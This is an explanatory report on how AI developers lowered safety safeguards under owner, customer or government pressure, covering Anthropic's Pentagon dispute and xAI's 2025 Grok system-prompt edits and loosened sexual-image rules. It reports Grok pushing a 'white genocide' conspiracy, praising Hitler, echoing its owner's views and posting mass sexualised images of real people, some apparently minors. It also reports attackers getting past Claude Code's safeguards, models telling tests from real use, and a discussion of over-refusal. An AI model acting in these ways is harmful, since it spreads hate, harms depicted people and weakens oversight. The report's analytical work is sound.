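# Reductions in safety safeguards at AI developers under owner pressure, and how they come to light

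## What a safeguard is, and who can lower it

In September 2025, the US Defense Department insisted on being able to use the AI model Claude for "all lawful uses". Claude's developer, Anthropic, then agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions on the department. Outsiders know this because Anthropic said so in a court petition a year later, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

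Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI are among the small number of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A safeguard is any measure such a developer uses to keep a model from causing harm, including training methods and promises on its website. A reduction is any change that weakens, narrows or removes a safeguard, or makes it optional, whatever the reason.

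Developers can make such changes fairly freely, because they wrote most of the rules themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert advisers, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. Requests from owners to lower a safeguard attract particular suspicion, because owners gain from an earlier release or a more heavily used product, and safeguards exist partly to restrain them.

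### Six kinds of safeguard

The earliest safeguards are applied in training, when the developer decides which text a model learns from and which answers to reward. These choices build habits into the model, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. A content filter is a separate program that checks requests or outputs and blocks some of them. The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. Developers also test the model for dangerous abilities before customers get it. Safety staff design and run these safeguards, and they object when something looks wrong. Written commitments include safety frameworks, as well as usage policies and contract terms that restrict what customers may do.

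The times in the table are rough, and the chain of command differs from company to company.

| Safeguard | How fast it can change | Who can order the change | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training choices | Days or weeks for an extra round of training, months for a new model | Research leaders, or an executive above them | Only the effects, by comparing answers before and after |
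| Content filters | Minutes to days | The team that runs the filter, or an executive | Partly: users notice when blocked requests start to go through |
| System prompt | Minutes | Anyone with authority over the live text, down to a single engineer | Nothing direct, unless the developer publishes the text or a user coaxes the model into repeating it |
| Pre-release tests | By the next release | Whoever sets the release date | Whatever the developer puts in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model |
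| Safety staff | A day for a dismissal, months for a team that shrinks as people leave | Executives | Departures, if the people leaving speak |
| Written commitments | As soon as the company posts a new text; longer for a contract | Executives, sometimes with the board's approval | A public policy in full, for anyone who kept the old copy; a private contract hardly at all |

An edit to a system prompt reaches every new conversation almost at once and can leave no public trace. Changes to a safety framework are slower and more formal, and outsiders catch them most easily because the framework is published on a website. This skews the record, so a long list of rewritten policies and a short list of altered filters may only reflect what outsiders could see.

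Tests matter more than their single row suggests, because other safeguards depend on their results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional protections in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that skips such a test never learns that it needs the extra protection, so it loses that safeguard too, without anyone deciding to drop it. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test programme can become less effective even if the company changes nothing about it.

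Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers who worked on guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026. Outsiders can see a resignation, but they seldom know what the person did or who took over the work, so they usually can't tell whether it weakened a safeguard.

### How owners press

Owner pressure is pressure from those who control or finance a company, whether a controlling shareholder, a founder who is also chief executive, or investors. It still counts as owner pressure if the owner justifies it by citing competition.

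The most direct way for an owner to lower a safeguard is to order it. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX's application to sell shares to the public, lists Musk as chief executive. SpaceX is xAI's parent company, so he can give xAI instructions without a shareholders' meeting. Such an order is easy to prove if someone kept the message, but very hard to prove if the owner gave it aloud.

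An owner can put pressure on safeguards without mentioning safety, by setting a launch date or a target for daily users that the safeguards make harder to meet. The financial pressure behind such targets can be large. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cloud-computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel. For a company with such large bills, every filter that turns away paying customers has a financial cost, even if nobody records it.

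Investors' expectations are vaguer still. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Before the share sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Company leaders can feel the effect of a discount without any investor contacting them. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School pointed to a tension between the company's wish for shareholders' money to race towards AI that acts more on its own and its admission in the same filing that safety might not keep up. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The founders are also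 important owners. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share that they hold together carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

Investors can also push towards more caution. CNA's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* reported that SpaceX had warned investors it could lose access to some markets because of official inquiries into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, a risk that shareholders have reason to mind.

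Another argument, based on competition, is that if one developer keeps a costly safeguard and its rivals do not, customers move to the rivals, the careful developer loses influence, and the world is no safer. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework uses similar reasoning, and thezvi reads the company's share filing the same way. Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee) on its own, but it will slow development only if the whole industry does.

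Competition is a sound reason to lower a safeguard when one company's restraint would change nothing except its market share. But every developer can make this argument at once by pointing to the others, and none can easily check what its rivals would have done. The argument also fits some safeguards far better than others. A pause of several months may well give a competitor the lead, but keeping a paragraph in a system prompt is less likely to. A company that cites competition to justify such a small change should give some account of the customers it was losing.

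### Pressure from a customer or a government

Anthropic's concession to the Defense Department was a reduction in safeguards, but no owner had asked for it. The Pentagon first pressed the company as a customer and, when that failed, as a government.

Anthropic kept two restrictions on Claude, which barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 he determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days. These dates come from a federal appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case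 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts ruled in opposite ways. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements on AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does,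 not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. The request was still pending two days later, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own work, while the California injunction against the other designation stands.

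The case also bears on who can lower a safeguard once it is part of a model. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A model can still refuse requests after a customer has removed a clause from the contract.

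Pressure from customers can become pressure from owners. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though Adevărul points out that this is the company's own estimate. Shareholders notice losses of that size. If a board later gave up the last two restrictions to win the contracts back, the pressure would have started with a customer and reached the board through the owners, so a fair account would have to name both.

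### Why a reduction need not be wrong

Models can refuse too many requests. A crude filter that reacts to the word "kill" will block someone who asks how to kill a frozen program, and a nurse who asks about a fatal dose usually wants to avoid giving one.

Because dangerous requests are rare, a strict filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer loosens it so that it catches 85% and wrongly blocks 0.1%, it will stop 85 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. About 9,000 more harmless requests get answered, and ten more dangerous ones get through. Whether that is a good trade depends on what one of those ten requests could lead to. It probably is for insults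 or crude jokes, but it is a terrible trade for instructions on growing a pathogen.

Something similar happened in the Pentagon case. The judges cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused tasks the government wanted done, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. Making a model refuse less is technically a reduction in safeguards, but few people would call this one a scandal.

Developers also set rules with limited knowledge. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. Such judgements will sometimes produce rules that are too strict, and a company should be free to correct them. But a company would also say a rule was too strict if its owner simply wanted the rule gone. Figures help to distinguish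 the two cases, because a developer that loosened a filter for good reasons should know how many harmless requests the old version blocked and how many harmful ones the new version lets through.

### Sorting the cases

Four questions apply to every case: what the company changed, who asked for it, what reason the company gave, and what followed. The answer to the last question does not establish what the change caused, because harm that follows a reduction may have other causes, and a model can misbehave for reasons its developer does not understand.

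The evidence for an answer comes in three grades. A point is *admitted* when the company confirms it in a post, a filing or testimony. It is *documented* when papers, code or successive versions of a policy establish it, whether or not the company agrees. It is *alleged* when someone claims it but neither the company nor a document has yet confirmed it. Anthropic's loosening of its military terms is admitted, but even an admission needs some care, since the company had a motive to stress in court how much it had already conceded.

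Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX is an example of the alleged grade. Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, saying that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, including that Grok might spread information about weapons of mass destruction. The companies had not commented when 凤凰网科技 published *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. The complaint gives only Kim's side, and a court may confirm or reject it.

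One case can have several grades. If a company admits that it shortened a test but denies that the chief executive demanded it, the change is admitted and the owner's part in it, the subject of most disputes, is only alleged.

A safeguard can also fail without anyone lowering it. Anthropic warned investors that its filters and monitoring may be circumvented, outdated or "inadvertently disabled". In September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets. The attackers got round safeguards that no one at Anthropic had relaxed as a favour to an owner. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's further warning to investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Most of the 2026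 incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) reached external computer systems were failures of this kind and are outside this report's subject. An incident is within the subject if someone had first cut the test, or loosened the barrier, that would have stopped the agent.

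## Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Three times in 2025, xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok and reversed the change within days, after users noticed that its answers had changed. People can use Grok in an app or on a website, but they can also tag it under a post on X, Musk's social network, where everyone in the thread sees the reply. A bad edit to Grok's instructions therefore becomes public much faster than one to a chatbot that answers only in private.

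### How an edit reaches every user

When someone sends Grok a question, xAI's servers give the model a single text containing the system prompt, then any context, such as the thread on X, and then the question. The servers assemble this text for each conversation, taking the system prompt from a file that xAI keeps. An engineer can therefore change Grok's instructions just by replacing that file, without changing the model or requiring anyone to install anything.

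As Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, models also generally follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user's instructions. One sentence added to the prompt can therefore change the answers to questions that its writer never thought about.

Developers test a new model because training has changed its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Editing the prompt does not change the weights, so it may not trigger those tests, even though the model can then behave quite differently from the version that passed them. Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report any systematic evaluation of their prompts and seem to revise them ad hoc. A second engineer may read the new line before it goes live, but reading a prompt does not reliably show how the model will respond to it. For example, "Keep it engaging" looks harmless, but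 it was part of what xAI later blamed for posts praising Hitler.

Prompt edits can tighten a safeguard just as quickly. Within months, Anthropic changed Claude's prompt from allowing some sexual and violent themes in creative writing to ruling out graphic content.

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, and some of its early answers embarrassed the company. Users shared screenshots in which Grok had answered that both Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, and it told some people that Musk "spreads lies". Within a week, users found a new line in the prompt. Grok was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. The line made Grok's answers less reliable on a subject in which its owner had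 a personal interest.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He called the edit "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). He also said that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". The line was probably live for less than a week, since Grok 3 was six days old when he responded.

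xAI's account is believable. The line was crude, users could read it, and the company gave it up without an argument. No published evidence contradicts the denial about Musk. But an employee can protect the boss's reputation without an order from him, and this edit came days after Grok had insulted him. Musk may have been the reason for the change without knowing about it.

Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", because open prompts had let users catch the problem. That is a fair argument for open prompts but a weaker defence of xAI's controls, since by his own account one person had changed the instructions for all users without approval.

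### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, in replies to unrelated posts, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the target of an organised extermination campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

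The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that some replies included the claim that Grok's creators had instructed it to accept the genocide "as real and racially motivated". Chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour, so this would be weak evidence by itself, but xAI confirmed much of it. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", and that this had violated its policies and "core values". The statement did not include the wording of the modification.

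Grok also posted replies that cast doubt on the accepted death toll of the Holocaust. When The Decoder reported on them, xAI had not yet said whether the same edit had caused them.

xAI said that this time it did have a review process for prompt changes, and that the person had bypassed it. The company did not disclose who that person was (Neowin, 2025) or what happened to the staff involved (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

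Musk had spoken publicly about the treatment of white farmers in South Africa, where he grew up, so the edit matched a known interest of his. xAI admitted that the edit was made, but any role for Musk is conjecture. An employee hoping to please him, a prankster or someone following an order could have made it, and the public evidence doesn't show which. xAI could have narrowed this down, because software companies normally log who made and approved a change, and it said it had investigated thoroughly. It published the time of the edit but no name.

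The explanation that a rogue employee made the change is also less reassuring the second time. It may be true, but it means that an employee could still make an unapproved edit to xAI's most public product three months after the first one.

xAI promised three remedies, which Gonzales lists: it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, review changes more strictly, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The public would be able to "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to the statement in IT-Online.

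### July: "MechaHitler"

By the summer Musk was complaining openly about Grok's politics. He had accused it of "parroting legacy media" (Fortune, 2025), and he invited users to post "divisive facts" for its training, by which he meant facts that were politically incorrect but true (*A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026). On July 4 he announced that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users would "notice a difference" (Maginative, 2025).

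xAI then edited the instructions repeatedly. The dates and wording below come from the company's published files, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Willison and Neumann and colleagues quote them, and from xAI's apology.

| Date in July 2025 | Change | In xAI's public files? |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | xAI adds lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if well substantiated | Yes |
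| 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update brings back old instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | No |
| 9 | xAI deletes the "not shy away" line | Yes |
| 12 | xAI adds "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" | Yes |
| 15 | xAI deletes a line that made Grok "okay with vulgarity" and adds "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" | Yes |

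On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism and called itself "MechaHitler". It also insulted Turkey's president and his late mother, and a Turkish court restricted access to its posts, according to eWeek. 404 Media later reported that a planned partnership between xAI and the US government fell apart after the episode.

xAI switched off the replies after 16 hours and apologised late on July 11 for what it called "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) sets out the explanation. The update of July 7 had by accident brought back "deprecated instructions", meaning old lines that xAI no longer meant to use. The company ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of the instructions to see which ones produce the bad answers. They traced the trouble to the line about not being afraid to offend,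 another about matching the tone of the post, and a third about replying "just like a human". Together, xAI said, these led Grok to favour an engaging reply over its "core values" and to echo whatever was already in the thread. If the thread was full of hate speech, so was the answer.

This account is more detailed than the one xAI gave in May, and it does not blame a rogue employee. It probably explains much of what happened on July 8, but over the holiday weekend, before the faulty update, Grok was already answering that Jewish executives dominate the big film studios and shape their output with progressive ideologies. Before the weekend edits, it had criticised such claims as antisemitic myths, according to NBC News reporting cited in MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. The lines xAI deliberately added to Grok's instructions are a likely cause, though a chatbot's answers vary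 too much to tie any single reply to a single line. Willison had suspected those public lines before xAI published its explanation.

On July 9, Musk attributed Grok's behavior to its being "too compliant to user prompts", but some of the Nazi references had appeared without user provocation. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt alone could explain them, because adding a few lines to the prompts of other companies' models doesn't make them produce Nazi content. If he is right, the prompt had such a large effect because Grok's training had not made it refuse reliably. Musk said something similar on July 12, when he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the model underneath the prompt.

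### How much of July came from Musk

The evidence of the owner's influence is much stronger for July than for the earlier episodes. In the same post of July 12, Musk wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". So he worked on the instructions himself, at least after the scandal. He described the task as avoiding both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. In another exchange, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his own causes, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

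Musk had publicly asked for a less "woke" Grok and advertised the July update in advance, and the lines xAI added that weekend were in keeping with what he wanted. It is reasonable to conclude that the company was carrying out his general wishes. However, no published message shows him ordering a particular line, and xAI says the old instructions returned by mistake.

To measure the effect of the edits, The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under system prompts from different dates, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). Overall, the edits shifted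 Grok in Musk's direction, though not on every question. The Times could run the test because xAI had published its prompts, but it could not test instructions missing from the public files.

Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9 without a safety report, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. This was another way for an owner's opinions to get into a model. xAI said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. If that account is right, nobody had told Grok to consult its owner. xAI's fix was the line about "independent analysis," as reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

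### What became of the promises

xAI did publish its prompts, and it deserves some credit for that. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted public prompts for several Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their frontier systems. Anthropic had published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024.

But the history of the public files does not include the instructions that xAI blamed for July 8, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Staff were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged xAI to publish each new prompt there automatically as it went live. Grok's website exposed the prompts for Grok's personas, including one described as "a crazy conspiracist". In late May 2026, an automated tracker, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, showed that the public files had last changed six months earlier. If the tracker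 is right, xAI had stopped updating them by about the end of 2025.

Outsiders can't inspect the stricter review, but what happened in July is a bad sign. xAI said a code update put instructions into Grok that the company did not intend to use, so either the review did not cover the code that assembles the prompt, or it failed to catch the problem. xAI published the weekend lines, so someone had presumably approved them. This suggests a different limit, since a review that only checks for approval will not stop an edit that the owner wants.

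The monitoring xAI had added since May also failed to stop the problem quickly. The faulty update went live at 11 p.m., xAI noticed bad answers the next morning, and Grok kept posting until about 3 p.m. The May problem, which occurred without such monitoring, had lasted only a few hours.

Undocumented changes continued in the autumn. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that migration is a genetic threat to ethnic groups. Between October 27 and November 3, 2025, Grok 4's scores on the Grok website ranged from 10 to 92 out of 100 and averaged 33. Between November 8 and 11, they stayed between 70 and 75. Through the API, which gives programmers direct access to the same model, the score was about 25 in both periods. On November 7, Musk had reposted a message that cited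 xAI insiders about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official record of one.

These early rounds were small, and the prompt may not be the cause. xAI may instead have started sending website users to Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that gave the claim exactly 70 in all 20 runs through the API later that month. The researchers could have checked whether the prompt was the cause if xAI had published a complete and current set of prompts.

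## Loosened limits on sexual images at xAI

While xAI was rewriting Grok's political instructions in the spring and summer of 2025, it was also relaxing its rules on sexual material. That change took months and ended in an international scandal at the turn of the year, when Grok posted large numbers of sexualised, altered photographs on X. Most were of women, but some were of people who looked like children.

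Most of the inside information comes from one newspaper, the Washington Post. Its February 2026 investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom spoke anonymously. Musk and xAI did not answer the reporters' detailed questions.

### From a staff waiver to an edit button

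In spring 2025 xAI asked its human data team to sign a waiver warning that they would see "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers to train the model on which kinds to repeat. Two former employees confirmed receiving the waiver, and the Post obtained a copy. By itself the waiver proves little about whether xAI loosened its limits, since staff who filter out disturbing material also have to see it and should be warned.

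xAI originally told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data so that Grok would not learn to make it, according to three of the Post's sources. Two people said this had changed by summer. One person who worked on the image generator heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and an employee on the audio side said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. The original rule was a training safeguard because a model that gets no feedback on a type of image is less likely to become good at producing it. The public learned of the reversal from former employees.

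After leaving his government post in May, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. Two people told the Post that he repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok. At the time, Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's list of free apps.

A few weeks after his return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Its instructions told it to be extremely jealous and sexually forward, and included the line "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions told it to add a question or a random story if the conversation stalled. The Post verified these lines in source code from Grok's website. They are the best documentary evidence that xAI designed its companions to increase the time users spent with them, because there is little other reason to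 make a chatbot act upset when a user leaves.

TechSpot reported that in August xAI added a "spicy mode" preset for sexual content to Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator.

### Few safety staff and many warnings

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The team worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok, so sexual images were only one of its concerns. The figure for the team's size is still only an allegation, though later accounts make it sound firmer. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, attributes it to internal documents, and the state of Virginia repeated it in a lawsuit, but the Post attributed it to two people. Later claims that safety was "dead" at xAI are also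 only allegations.

Other safety duties fell to a small group of senior leaders. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, shortly before the release that caused the scandal. Their reasons are not public.

X had its own safety staff, who worked under the same owner because xAI had bought the social network. Two people told the Post that these teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Virginia also alleges that X laid off about half of its trust-and-safety engineers in November 2025, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

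Users had raised the problem in public by then, including in a June 2025 post about Grok's responses to requests to undress women in photos, which got more than 27 million views. The employee on the image generator had often seen such requests since the spring and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. If that estimate is even roughly right, xAI may never have had a working barrier against undressing real people. In that case, the company had failed to build that safeguard, and the reductions were the reversed labelling rule and whatever content limits it loosened.

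In December xAI merged its editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account alter a picture. Shortly before Christmas an "edit image" button appeared that worked on any image on the platform, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users no longer had to save a stranger's photo and upload it elsewhere. When someone tagged Grok under a photo, the bot posted the result publicly, often where the person in the photo could see it.

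### Did Musk order it?

The Post's sources connect Musk with the new metric and the push for popularity. They do not describe him ordering the new labelling rule or the removal of a particular filter. In *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds retold the investigation in stronger terms, writing that Musk told engineers to emphasize sexual features.

Virginia, which sued on November 23, 2026, along with Oregon, goes further and alleges that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen content restrictions on Grok Imagine. Associated Press' *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses* points out that both lawsuits rely heavily on news investigations, so the allegation may repeat the same reporting. If the cases reach discovery and the companies must hand over internal messages, the states may be able to prove more.

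Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for defying polite opinion. She is a rare first-hand witness to his instructions, but she is also suing xAI and fighting Musk for custody. The word "based" also does not necessarily refer to sexual content.

There is therefore good evidence of general pressure from the owner, but little evidence of a specific order. Musk may not have needed to give one, because staff who hear at every meeting that the owner wants longer conversations can work out that a rule against sexual content hinders that goal.

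### Why the existing filters failed

Platforms catch much child abuse material by comparing uploads with known images. Once investigators have confirmed that an image is illegal, a program converts it to a short code, called a hash, and stores the hash in a shared database. The platform computes a hash for each new upload and blocks the upload if its hash matches or nearly matches a stored one. Many systems can still detect a known image after it has been resized or compressed.

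The program recognises only pictures that someone has already reported, and cannot detect children or nudity as such. A new image from Grok is not in any database, and neither is the photo it was made from, which was usually an ordinary snapshot. After a complaint, the platform can add the new image's hash and stop further copies, but the next user's request produces a different image with a different hash. One of the Post's sources said that X's filters were ill-equipped for the new wave of AI-made nudity.

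To stop new images, a developer has to judge them before they appear. It can screen the wording of the request, or have a second model check the finished picture for nudity and apparent age. It can also refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photo, which avoids having to guess ages. CIR's *Grok'd* notes that ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before generating an image, that Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content, and that both have seen far less visible abuse. The comparison is slightly skewed in their favor because neither posts its pictures directly in a social network's threads, but xAI could have used those filters too.

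According to Virginia's complaint, the system prompt material that xAI published also told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. This is reasonable for "girl", which people often use for grown women, but much less so for "teenage", since five of the seven teenage years come before 18.

### Counting the images

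Because Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, outsiders could collect and count them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, produced the best-known estimate. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported it in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, alongside a separate count by The New York Times. Earlier that month, Bouchaud (2026) published a count for AI Forensics, a European research group, in *Grok Unleashed*.

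| Count | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or coated in sexual-looking fluid | 65%; sexualised images of apparent children, 0.5% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, with no filter for content | December 25 to January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53%; young-looking girls and women in minimal attire, 0.15% |

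CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in those 11 days. It found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled that up to its headline estimate of about 3 million. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the 101 that appeared to show children became an estimate of 23,338.

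The sample is so large that chance could shift the 3 million estimate by only about 1%. The estimate for children is much less certain because it is based on 101 images. Chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age, which are likely when a picture shows someone who could be 17 or 20.

The Times used different data and software. One AI model looked for women in the images, a second judged whether the images were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times applied the resulting share to 4.4 million images from nine days and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure for women was almost two million over a slightly longer period, according to The Independent. The close agreement matters because CCDH is a longtime critic of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on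 hate speech. A court dismissed that case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, put the sexualised share at 85%, higher than the share in either analysis.

CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children has less support. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini model pick out people who appeared to be 18 or younger, about 2% of the images, then examined those by hand and found 30 pictures of young-looking girls or women in minimal attire. At that rate, the 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such pictures, less than a third of CCDH's estimate. The two study periods overlap by only four days, December 29 to January 1, and the definitions differ, so Bouchaud's count does not refute CCDH's. But it suggests that "thousands" is safer than "23,000". Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which treats a central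 estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image meets the legal definition.

None of the counts measures consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests. CCDH's definition would include a bikini picture that a man requested of himself as a joke, and Musk shared such a picture on December 31. But the counts leave out everything people made privately in the Grok app or on its website.

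Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and about 14 times as many in the next nine. His bikini picture probably encouraged people to try the feature, but the edit button was also new, so the figures don't show how much of the increase each caused.

### Musk's denial

In January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and added "Literally zero". He said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of its prompts leads to something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

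Musk's first statement could be true without answering the charge. It is only about naked children, and most of the pictures the researchers counted showed people in swimwear or underwear. It is also limited to what Musk was aware of.

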